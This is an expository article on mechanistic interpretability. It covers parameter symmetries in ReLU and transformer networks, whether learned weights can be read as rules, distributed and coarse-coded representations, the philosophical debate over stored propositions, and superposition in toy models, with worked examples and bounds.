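# Interpreting the learned parameters of neural networks: distributed and superposed representations, and whether weights can be read as rules

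## What a network's parameters are and what reading them would mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, and its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called its parameters. People choose how the units connect and which procedure sets the parameters, but they do not choose the parameters themselves, of which a language model has anywhere from millions to trillions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those mechanisms, somewhat as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. In its most ambitious form, it would turn the parameters into rules, which are statements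 of a condition and an effect that a person can write down and check apart from the network.

### Parameters, activations and training

A parameter, or weight, sets how strongly one quantity in the network affects another, and after training it stays the same for every input. An activation is a value the network computes while processing a particular input. *Paper Summary*, a 2026 post by the interpretability company Goodfire about its work on splitting up a language model's weights, compares parameters to code and activations to thoughts. The comparison is loose, but parameters are like code in that they determine what the network does on every input, including new ones, while activations only show what it did on the inputs people have tried.

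The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with one further parameter, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87, and the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns this into 0.70. This output is an activation, which changes with the inputs while the four parameters stay the same. A more common choice of $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and a layer between input and output is a hidden layer. A network built this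 way is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

Training starts from small random parameters. The network processes some examples, and a loss function measures how wrong the outputs are. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The training procedure adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. For networks that output probabilities, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats. Giving the correct answer a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and giving equal probability to each of 4,096 words gives a loss of 8.32 nats.

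This procedure does not specify what a hidden neuron should do. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, the word "hidden" is used because the training data show only the desired final output, and the learning algorithm determines everything in between.

### A network small enough to read

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and its value is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute it. Such a unit draws one straight line through the plane of inputs, and no line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Two hidden ReLU neurons are enough, though. Goodfellow and colleagues give this solution, which Jurafsky and Martin also use:

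$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The network has nine parameters: four hidden weights, all equal to 1; hidden biases of 0 and −1; output weights of 1 and −2; and an output bias of 0.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Sums before the ReLU | Hidden activations $(h_1, h_2)$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
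| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | (2, 1) | 0 |

These weights can be read as rules. The first neuron counts the inputs that are on. The second is active only when both inputs are on, and it then subtracts 2 from the output. We can test the rule about the second neuron by ablation, which means removing or shrinking part of a network to see what changes. Changing the output weight of −2 to 0 gives the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the output for (1,1) changes, and it rises by 2, as the rule predicts.

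Trained networks rarely come out this tidy. The textbook chapter itself warns that gradient descent would usually not find such clean, integer-valued solutions. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting points and got six distinct networks. These fell into two families that compute different functions, although both give the right answers for XOR. It is easy to see by hand how that can happen. The network

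$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

also computes XOR, and its natural reading is "the first input without the second, or the second without the first". For the input (0.5, 0.5) it outputs 0, where the counting network outputs 1. So a rule needs a stated range of inputs, and two networks with the same answers inside that range may call for different rules.

Conversely, very different parameters can compute exactly the same function on every input. For example, we can list the counting network's two hidden neurons in the other order and then rescale them. We multiply the incoming weights and bias of the "both on" neuron by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, then do the same to the counting neuron with a factor of one half. The hidden weights are now 10, 10, 0.5 and 0.5, the biases −10 and 0, and the output weights −0.2 and 2. On (1,1) the hidden activations are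 10 and 1, and the output is −2 + 2 = 0, as before.

Reordering neurons is called permutation symmetry, and it works for any layer whose neurons share one nonlinearity. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ orderings, which for 1,000 neurons is a number with 2,568 digits. The rescaling is called scaling symmetry. It works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, so the factor passes through the neuron and cancels on the way out. Each hidden neuron has its own free factor, so the nine parameters of the XOR network have only seven degrees of freedom that affect the function. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that ReLU networks have no other symmetries, at least among quasianalytic maps of the full parameter space (roughly, maps so smooth that their behaviour near one point determines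 them everywhere).

Some networks have more freedom than that. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several ways this arises. If a neuron never becomes active, small changes to its incoming weights do not affect the network's function. If two neurons in consecutive layers are never active together, the weight between them is free to vary, so its value is not meaningful. The paper's experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that such extra symmetries become more likely with depth and less likely as width and input dimension grow together. Their absence helps anyone trying to read the weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports that one can often reconstruct a network's parameters from its function alone, up to permutation and scaling.

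Spare neurons add more ways to change the weights without changing the function. One could split the "both on" neuron into two copies, each with an outgoing weight of −1, or add a neuron whose outgoing weight is 0. Theiss and colleagues measured how similar a network's hidden activations are for each pair of inputs. They found that two networks with spare neurons can compute exactly the same function even when these patterns of similarity are nearly uncorrelated between the two networks.

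### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A matrix of parameters called the embedding turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

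Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several heads that work in parallel and add their results to the stream. A head has four matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, which affect its output only through two products. The query-key (QK) circuit gives each pair of positions a score $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, which determines how much the head draws on position $j$ when it works at position $i$. The output-value (OV) circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from there. MLP layers then process each position separately. They contain hidden neurons of the kind described above, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating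 each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Researchers often need to compare these probabilities before and after an ablation. They can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum P \ln (P/Q)$, where $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ is the altered one. It is 0 when the two are identical, increases as they differ more, and is measured in nats, like the loss. A KL divergence above zero means that the removed part affected the predictions, but only the loss shows whether that part made them better or worse.

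Elhage and colleagues could read rules almost directly from the weights of a very simple transformer, with one attention layer and no MLP. They multiplied each head's circuits through the embedding and unembedding to get tables about triples of tokens. One rule might be to raise the probability of "mind" if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in". The tables also explain a class of mistakes. A head stores which earlier token to attend to separately from what to predict, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

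The symmetries of attention are another reason to read the products. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries of common architectures, and attention weights can change in many more ways than a ReLU layer's without affecting the output. Multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the key matrix gives the same attention scores. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes a similar freedom in the OV circuit, and the order of the heads is also arbitrary. The residual stream has no preferred axes either, because rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A single entry of a query matrix therefore means nothing alone, whereas the QK product stays the same under every such change inside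 the head.

### Five conditions for a rule set

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. Reading the weights as a rule set asks for somewhat more. A parameter set is readable in this sense to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. The weights divide into parts.
2. Each part has a condition and an effect that a person can state.
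3. The parts combine predictably, so that someone who knows them separately can work out what they do together.
4. The description is much shorter than the weights.
5. The reading is not one of many equally good ones.

The XOR network divides easily into its two neurons, but Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that neurons, attention heads and layers are not the natural parts of trained networks, since a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Goodfire looks for other parts, and its requirements suggest what a good division would be. The parts should add up exactly to the original weights, and each should be mathematically simple. On any given text, the model should need as few of them as possible and behave the same however the others are changed.

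Describing what one part does is of limited use if its effect depends on the other parts. Elhage and colleagues mention that an attention head might have a weight of zero for some token because another head already does that job. Such redundancy also complicates ablation. In the XOR network with the split "both on" neuron, removing one copy leaves an output of 1 for (1,1), and removing both gives 2. These effects add up, so their combined effect is still predictable. But if a second part takes over only when the first is missing, removing either one alone may change nothing, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

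Length is a separate obstacle, even for the one-layer transformer. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded OV table of a single head has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of that model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, in that no algorithmic mystery remains but there is far too much for anyone to hold in mind. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports the same effect in a model that also has an MLP layer. It rewrites the model as virtual weights, the direct effects of one interpretable unit on another, by multiplying together the matrices in between. This turns 2.9 million parameters into roughly 331 million virtual weights. Each virtual weight may be easier to interpret than an original parameter, but before any shortening, the list of them is about a hundred times as long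 as the list of original parameters.

Reordering or rescaling a network's neurons can change its parameters without changing its outputs. This breaks a rule that refers to "neuron 2" or to "a weight of 10", but not a rule about the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Rival readings that predict the same outputs are harder to deal with. On the four binary inputs, "count, and subtract 2 if both are on" and "one input without the other" agree completely. For the counting network, only the counting rule matches the computation as well as the outputs, because the network contains a neuron that is active only when both inputs are on and no neuron that compares the two. In a network with spare neurons, the weights may not settle the matter, and a further criterion is needed. One such criterion is to take the parameters with the smallest norm (overall size). Theiss and colleagues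 proved that, under certain conditions, this leaves a single pattern of similarity among the hidden activations, in which each feature counts in proportion to what it contributes to the function.

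## Local and distributed representations

In the XOR network, one hidden neuron is active only when both inputs are on, so anyone reading the weights can name it. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a code local if it uses one unit for each item. In a distributed code, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. Four on-off units can distinguish four items with a local code and up to sixteen with a distributed one.

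In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton grants that local codes are easy to understand and to write by hand. But they are very inefficient for things that have parts. A local code would need a separate neuron for "big yellow Volkswagen", which the network would have to either set aside in advance or create on the spot.

### Coarse coding

Distributed codes can also be more precise than local ones. Suppose that 36 on-off units encode the position of a dot in a square 12 cm wide. A local code divides the square into 36 tiles, each 2 cm wide, and gives each tile its own unit. Only one unit is on at a time, and it locates the dot to within 2 cm in each direction.

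Now let each unit cover a tile 4 cm wide. Nine such tiles fill the square, so the 36 units make four complete grids. The first grid has its lines at 0, 4 and 8 cm. We shift the second grid 1 cm to the right and 1 cm up, the third by 2 cm and the fourth by 3 cm, and any part of a tile that extends past one edge wraps around to the opposite edge. Any dot now turns on four units, one in each grid. Each unit alone only narrows the position down to a 4 cm tile, but the dot must lie where the four tiles overlap, which is a square 1 cm wide. With tiles 6 cm wide, the same units make nine grids of four tiles and locate the dot even more precisely.

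| Tile width | Units on for one dot | Width of the square that contains the dot | Positions told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 1 | 2 cm | 36 |
| 4 cm | 4 | 1 cm | 144 |
| 6 cm | 9 | 0.67 cm | 324 |

Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding. Their version uses circular zones with randomly placed centres. The code changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so they measure accuracy by counting the crossings along a line of fixed length. For $n$ zones of radius $r$ in a space of $k$ dimensions, the accuracy $a$ follows

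$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}$$

In two dimensions, doubling the radius doubles the accuracy, as in the table when the tiles go from 2 cm to 4 cm. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32.

The code can be ambiguous when there are two dots. With the 4 cm tiles, dots at (1.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 5.5) turn on the same eight units as dots at (1.5, 5.5) and (3.5, 3.5). In every grid the two dots share either a column or a row, so swapping their heights does not change which units turn on. With the 2 cm tiles, the two pairs would turn on different sets of units. This is a case of the binding problem, because the code contains the right coordinates but does not record which ones belong together. As a rough rule, Hinton and colleagues recommend zones about as wide as the gaps between points present at the same time.

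Coarse coding has another limitation. If the effects of the active units simply add up, nearby dots will have similar effects on the rest of the network, because they turn on mostly the same units. That suits tasks in which neighbours need similar treatment. Words seem to be the opposite case, since "cat" and "cot" look alike but have unrelated meanings. Hinton and colleagues show that a distributed code can cope even so. In their scheme, each middle unit responds to a set of $w$ words and supports every feature of meaning that any of those words has. Each word turns on $u$ middle units, and a feature of meaning becomes active only if all $u$ of them support it. If a proportion $p$ of words have a certain feature, the chance that it becomes active for a word that lacks it is

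$$f = \left(1 - (1-p)^{w-1}\right)^u$$

With $w = 20$ and $u = 10$, the network needs only half as many middle units as words. The value of $f$ is about 0.000000025 for a feature that 1% of words have, but 0.23 for one that 10% have. So the scheme works only if each meaning uses a small fraction of the available features.

### Hinton's family trees

In these examples a person chose what each unit responds to. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) let training determine this. The network had to learn two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to turn on the output units for the right people. The input was local, with one unit for each of the 24 people and each of the 12 relationships, so it contained no information about which people were alike.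 The person units fed into only six hidden units, and the relationship units fed into another six. Both groups fed into a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then the 24 outputs.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees and then examined the weights into the six hidden units for people. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of these properties. No unit encoded the person's sex, probably because each relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman). One of the hidden units for relationships encoded the sex of the answer. Hinton tested the network on the remaining four facts, a very small test, and it got all four right in one run and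 three in another.

Hinton says the units that combine a person with a relationship encode "micro-inferences". One such inference might be that if the person is old and the relationship joins people of the same age, the answer is also an old person. Like a rule, this has a condition and an effect, but it applies to many facts and rarely determines an answer alone. Hinton also concedes that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made of very many statistical laws, especially if working out their predictions took heavy computation.

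### Three meanings of "distributed"

People who call a network distributed may mean that many units represent each item, that each unit helps represent many items, or that each weight is used for many items. One of these can be true without the others. The family-tree network represents "Colin" as a pattern over six hidden units, but a network could also use ten units for Colin alone, and that code would be easy to read. The generation unit helps represent all 24 people, and it is also easy to read because the people it groups together belong to the same generation.

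Sharing weights lets a network generalise. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the outgoing weights of every unit that is active for chimpanzees. Some of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network tends to predict that gorillas like onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like them, further changes confine the knowledge to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

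They also trained a small network to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings through 20 middle units. Removing any one middle unit typically caused a few more errors on several words rather than the complete loss of one word. In another test, they added noise to all the weights into and out of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. They then retrained the network with a few words left out. Performance on the omitted words also improved substantially, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the other words. A network with a separate unit for each word would not behave this way.

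A weight can also affect the computation for an item without storing anything about that item. If a unit is active for both cats and cars, its weight to "has whiskers" changes the computation for cars, even though the weight is needed only for cats. Superposition is a separate matter that concerns the number of features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that when features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron. In the family-tree network, the six units for people were enough to give nationality, generation and branch one unit each.

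### Can a part of the weights store one proposition?

Networks like these started a debate in philosophy about the ordinary idea of belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then there are no such things as beliefs. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states. A person can lose one belief and keep the rest, and one belief may cause an action while another plays no part in it.
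2. In a network with widely distributed weights, whose hidden units have no clear meaning, no separate part stores any one proposition.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored proposition played a part in producing an output.
4. So if such networks are the best psychological account of human memory, nothing in people matches the common-sense description of a belief, and we should give up beliefs as chemists gave up phlogiston.

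Ramsey and colleagues used two small networks to illustrate the step in their argument that matters most for reading weights. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 weights and biases in total. Eight binary inputs encoded the subject of a sentence and the other eight encoded the predicate. They trained the network on 16 propositions until its output was above 0.9 for the ten true ones, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for the six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". It also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though neither was in the training set. Network B learned the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues argued that none of these differences corresponded to the added proposition. They did not argue that human memory works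 like these networks.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because, as with XOR, two networks trained on the same 16 propositions from different random starting points might differ as widely as A and B do. Adding the new proposition to the trained Network A and seeing which weights have to change would be more informative.

Ramsey and colleagues coded "eggs" as 11001000, and the first two digits are 0 in their code for every other predicate. The eight weights that leave those two input units therefore have no effect on the network's answers to the original 16 propositions. Adjusting four of these weights, one for each hidden unit, can give "Fish have eggs" the same hidden activations as "Fish have scales". The network then answers "true" to "Fish have eggs", and its original 16 answers stay the same. The four weights are not specific to this proposition, because they would also affect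 "Dogs have eggs". The example also depends on an accident of the coding, and it does not show that the original 16 propositions are stored separately from one another. Still, it shows that a network of this design can keep some of its knowledge in separate weights, so the second step needs checking for each trained network.

### Replies to the argument

One objection that Ramsey and colleagues discuss is that each proposition may have a separate store that is hard to see. For example, a computer can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, and someone who knows the system can still erase that sentence alone. They concede that discovering such a store would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to critics to show that one is likely. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts that can each extend over many individual weights, is one way to look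 for such a store.

Another suggestion is that a belief is the pattern of hidden activations that its proposition produces. Ramsey and colleagues answer that this pattern exists only while the network processes the proposition, whereas people keep beliefs when they are not using them. The network's disposition to produce the pattern persists, but the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to be active while another is inactive.

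Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejects the move from the second step to the third, because a representation can have effects without having its own part of the network. Egan adds that things can be separate at one level of description but not at the level below. In molecular genetics, for example, the sickle-cell gene has a distinct role in causing the disease, yet the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, present a concrete network as a counterexample. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in this network even though the representation is distributed.

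Egan's argument is more useful for defending the reality of beliefs than for reading weights. A stored proposition might be real at a higher level of description, but to predict what changing particular weights will do, a reader also needs to know how the proposition relates to those weights.

One could instead identify a stored proposition by what would happen without it. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich attributes to the philosopher Andy Clark the idea that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich objects that a detective may have two independent reasons to conclude that the butler is lying. The detective might use only one, but if it were missing, the other could take its place. Ablation has the same problem in a network with backup parts, because another part may take over from the one removed.

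Experiments could settle much of the dispute about the second step. A critic of Ramsey and colleagues would have to find a part of the weights, possibly spread over many units, whose removal erases only one proposition. Removing several parts together would help to reveal backups. The critic should also find a recognisable counterpart in networks trained from other starting points or on slightly different facts, because Ramsey and colleagues claim that networks which store "Dogs have fur" share nothing that a theory of networks can describe. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment, the network recovered words that were left out of its retraining. This counts against independent parts in that network, since retraining on some words should not repair a separate store for others.

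A network might also have separable parts that do not correspond to individual facts. The family-tree network seems to be an example, because each of its hidden units encodes a property, such as generation, that many facts depend on. Such a network could not be read as a set of rules with one rule per fact, but it might still be read as a set of more general rules.

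## Superposition: more features than dimensions

The family-tree network had enough units to give each main property its own. A language model may have millions of properties, or features, to represent, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", while its residual stream typically has only thousands of dimensions. In superposition, each feature has its own direction, but the directions overlap. The overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once, and most features are absent from any given passage.

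### An exact definition

Suppose a layer has $m$ dimensions and its inputs have $d$ features with values $f_1, \dots, f_d$. If each feature corresponds to a direction $w_i$, the layer's activations are

$$h = Wf = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + \dots + f_dw_d$$

where the directions are the columns of the matrix $W$. At most $m$ directions can all be at right angles to one another. If $d$ is larger than $m$, some pairs must overlap, which means that their inner product $w_i \cdot w_j$ is not zero. Reading the activations along $w_i$ then also picks up $w_i \cdot w_j$ times the value of feature $j$. This error is interference.

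Overlap is not enough for superposition, because a layer could also squash features together and lose them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, adopt a definition by Prieto and colleagues with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

1. each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, and
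2. a single decoder, meaning a function from $h$ back to feature values $\hat f_i$, recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always predicting the average. A set of fewer than $m$ features can meet both conditions, so Shi and colleagues also count the recoverable features per dimension. Only a count above 1 shows that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

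### Two features in one dimension

Suppose two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. We store them in opposite directions along a single dimension, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU decoder estimates the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

| Features $(f_1, f_2)$ | Activation $h$ | Decoded values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
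| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The decoder fails only when both features are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so $R^2 = 1 - p/(1-p)$. Recovery becomes nearly perfect as the features become sparser, with $R^2$ rising from 0.89 when $p$ is 0.1 to 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01.

A linear decoder cannot do this. Its best estimate of the first feature is $p + h/2$, which is too low by almost half when only that feature is on and about half a unit below zero when only the other is on. Each feature contributes half the variance of $h$, so $R^2$ is exactly 1/2 however sparse the features are. A researcher using a linear probe on this layer might conclude that it represents the features badly, although the next layer could recover them almost perfectly with two ReLU neurons.

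The alternative is to store one feature exactly and always decode the other as 0. That gives an expected squared error of $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for the shared dimension. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half.

### Rotated and distributed codes

Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature, without superposition. Suppose two features each have their own neuron. If we rotate this code by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere and rotating back restores the original code. Researchers dispute how often superposition is the cause of polysemanticity.

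*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a distributed code need not involve superposition either. For example, four neurons can represent four features with the directions (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Every neuron takes part in every feature, but every pair of directions has an inner product of zero. Conversely, the two features above share a dimension even though each uses only one unit.

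How much overlap a code can tolerate depends on which features occur together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. When only one colour is present, the readings along the other two directions are negative, and a ReLU removes them. But a dark red, with one third of full red and nothing else, has the same position in the plane as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours can be present at a time, every position stands for a single mixture. Hinton's coarse code had a similar limit when there were two dots.

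### The toy model

These codes are designed by hand. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition by itself. They made up inputs with $d$ features, each of which was 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress the features into $m$ dimensions and then rebuild them:

$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

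Because both steps use the same matrix, the network reads each feature along the direction in which it was written. The loss was

$$L = \sum_f \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - f'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version of the network without the ReLU stored only the five most important features, however sparse the features were. The ReLU version did the same when the features were dense. As they became sparser, it stored more than five, at first by pairing some of the less important ones in opposite directions along the same dimension, and the most important features were the last to share a dimension.

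The difference comes from inputs with only one active feature, which dominate when sparsity is high. If only feature $j$ is active, the reading for feature $i$ is proportional to the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$. If the overlap is negative, the ReLU sets the reading to 0, so the overlap adds nothing to the loss. A slightly negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap, although it shrinks the values of active features. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and storing more than $m$ features never lowers it.

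The switch from dropping a feature to storing it can be abrupt, and with two features, one dimension and no biases we can work out where it happens. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second an importance $I$ of at most 1, and let $p = 1 - S$. Dropping the second feature costs $Ip/3$, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. Storing the two in opposite directions costs something only when both are active. Both outputs are then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the cost is $(1+I)p^2/6$. The second option is cheaper when

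$$p < \frac{2I}{1+I}$$

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, it is worth storing once $p$ falls below 0.18. At that point the better solution switches from the weights (1, 0) to (1, −1).

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity, and the results had similar sharp borders. However, in a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases and found that the best weights change smoothly with sparsity in part of the diagram. When both features are important and dense, the best solution gives them the same direction, so the network outputs only their average.

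In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the stored features formed regular shapes. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues defined the share of a dimension that a feature receives:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension of its own has a share of 1. As sparsity changed, the shares clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape.

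| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of finding how electrons confined to a sphere spread out. In the toy model, each shape occupies its own dimensions, at right angles to those of the others, so features interfere only with others in their own small group.

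Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research independently replicated the basic results, so the existence of superposition in such networks is not in doubt. It is less certain that the shapes matter in other networks. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are partly a quirk of this model, and the Redwood researchers found that the boundaries between dropping a feature, making it share dimensions and giving it its own dimension look quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues describe a related model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) in which many features tend to share one large block of dimensions instead of forming small shapes.

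### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

Features arranged in a triangle or pentagon overlap heavily, which works only if they are very sparse. Overlaps can be much smaller in high-dimensional spaces. The inner product of two random vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions is a sum of $m$ terms that are as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. Its typical size is $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.5 in 4 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096.

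Larger overlaps quickly become rare. The probability that two random directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$, so one can find about $e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions with no two overlapping by more than $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this guarantees room for about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192.

The overlaps cannot all be zero. Shi and colleagues give the classical lower bound on their size. The squared overlaps of $d$ directions of length 1, summed over all ordered pairs, total at least $d(d-m)/m$. When $d$ is much larger than $m$, this averages about $1/m$ per pair. Random directions already come close to that average.

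Interference adds up, so small overlaps between pairs do not guarantee that a layer can represent many features at once. Suppose $k$ features are active, each with a value of at most 1, and no overlap exceeds $\mu$. The interference in any one reading is then at most $k\mu$. To keep this bound from exceeding $\varepsilon$, $\mu$ must be at most $\varepsilon/k$. But $\mu$ cannot be much smaller than $1/\sqrt m$ when there are many more features than dimensions, so this argument requires a width $m$ of roughly $k^2/\varepsilon^2$.

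### How width depends on the decoder

According to Shi and colleagues, Garg and colleagues (2026) proved that the argument from pairwise overlaps gives nearly the best possible bound for linear decoders. For a fixed tolerance, a width of order $k^2 \log d$ is enough for one linear map to recover every combination of $k$ active features, and a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$ is necessary. The lower bound holds when $d$ is large and $k$ grows no faster than $\log d$.

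Sparse optimisation needs far less width. Given $h$, it looks for the feature vector with the smallest total size $\sum_i |f_i|$ among those that could have produced $h$. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, this recovers any $k$ active features exactly with a width of order $k\log(d/k)$. For ten active features out of a million, $k^2\log d$ is about 1,400 and $k\log(d/k)$ is about 115, ignoring constant factors.

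The toy model's decoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, is closer to what a network layer can compute in one step. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied when this decoder can identify which features are on, if each feature is either 0 or 1. The answer depends on whether the decoder must work for every combination of features or only for most random ones.

| Decoder | What it recovers | Order of width that suffices |
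|---|---|---|
| One linear map | the values of any $k$ active features, to within a tolerance | $k^2 \log d$ |
| Linear map, then ReLU | which features are on, for any $k$ of them (random directions) | $k^2 \log d$ |
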